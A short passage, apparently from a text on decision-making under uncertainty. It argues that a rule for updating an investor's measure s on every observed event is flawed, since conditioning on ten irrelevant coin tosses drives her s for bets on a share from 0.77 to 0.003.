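Under this rule, learning many details can sharply lower a person's s, even if the details are irrelevant. Any particular sequence of ten coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If the investor watches ten tosses unrelated to the share and updates on the exact sequence, her s for bets on the share falls from 0.77 to 0.003. To avoid this, she would have to leave irrelevant news out of the events she considers, but the rule does not specify which news is irrelevant.
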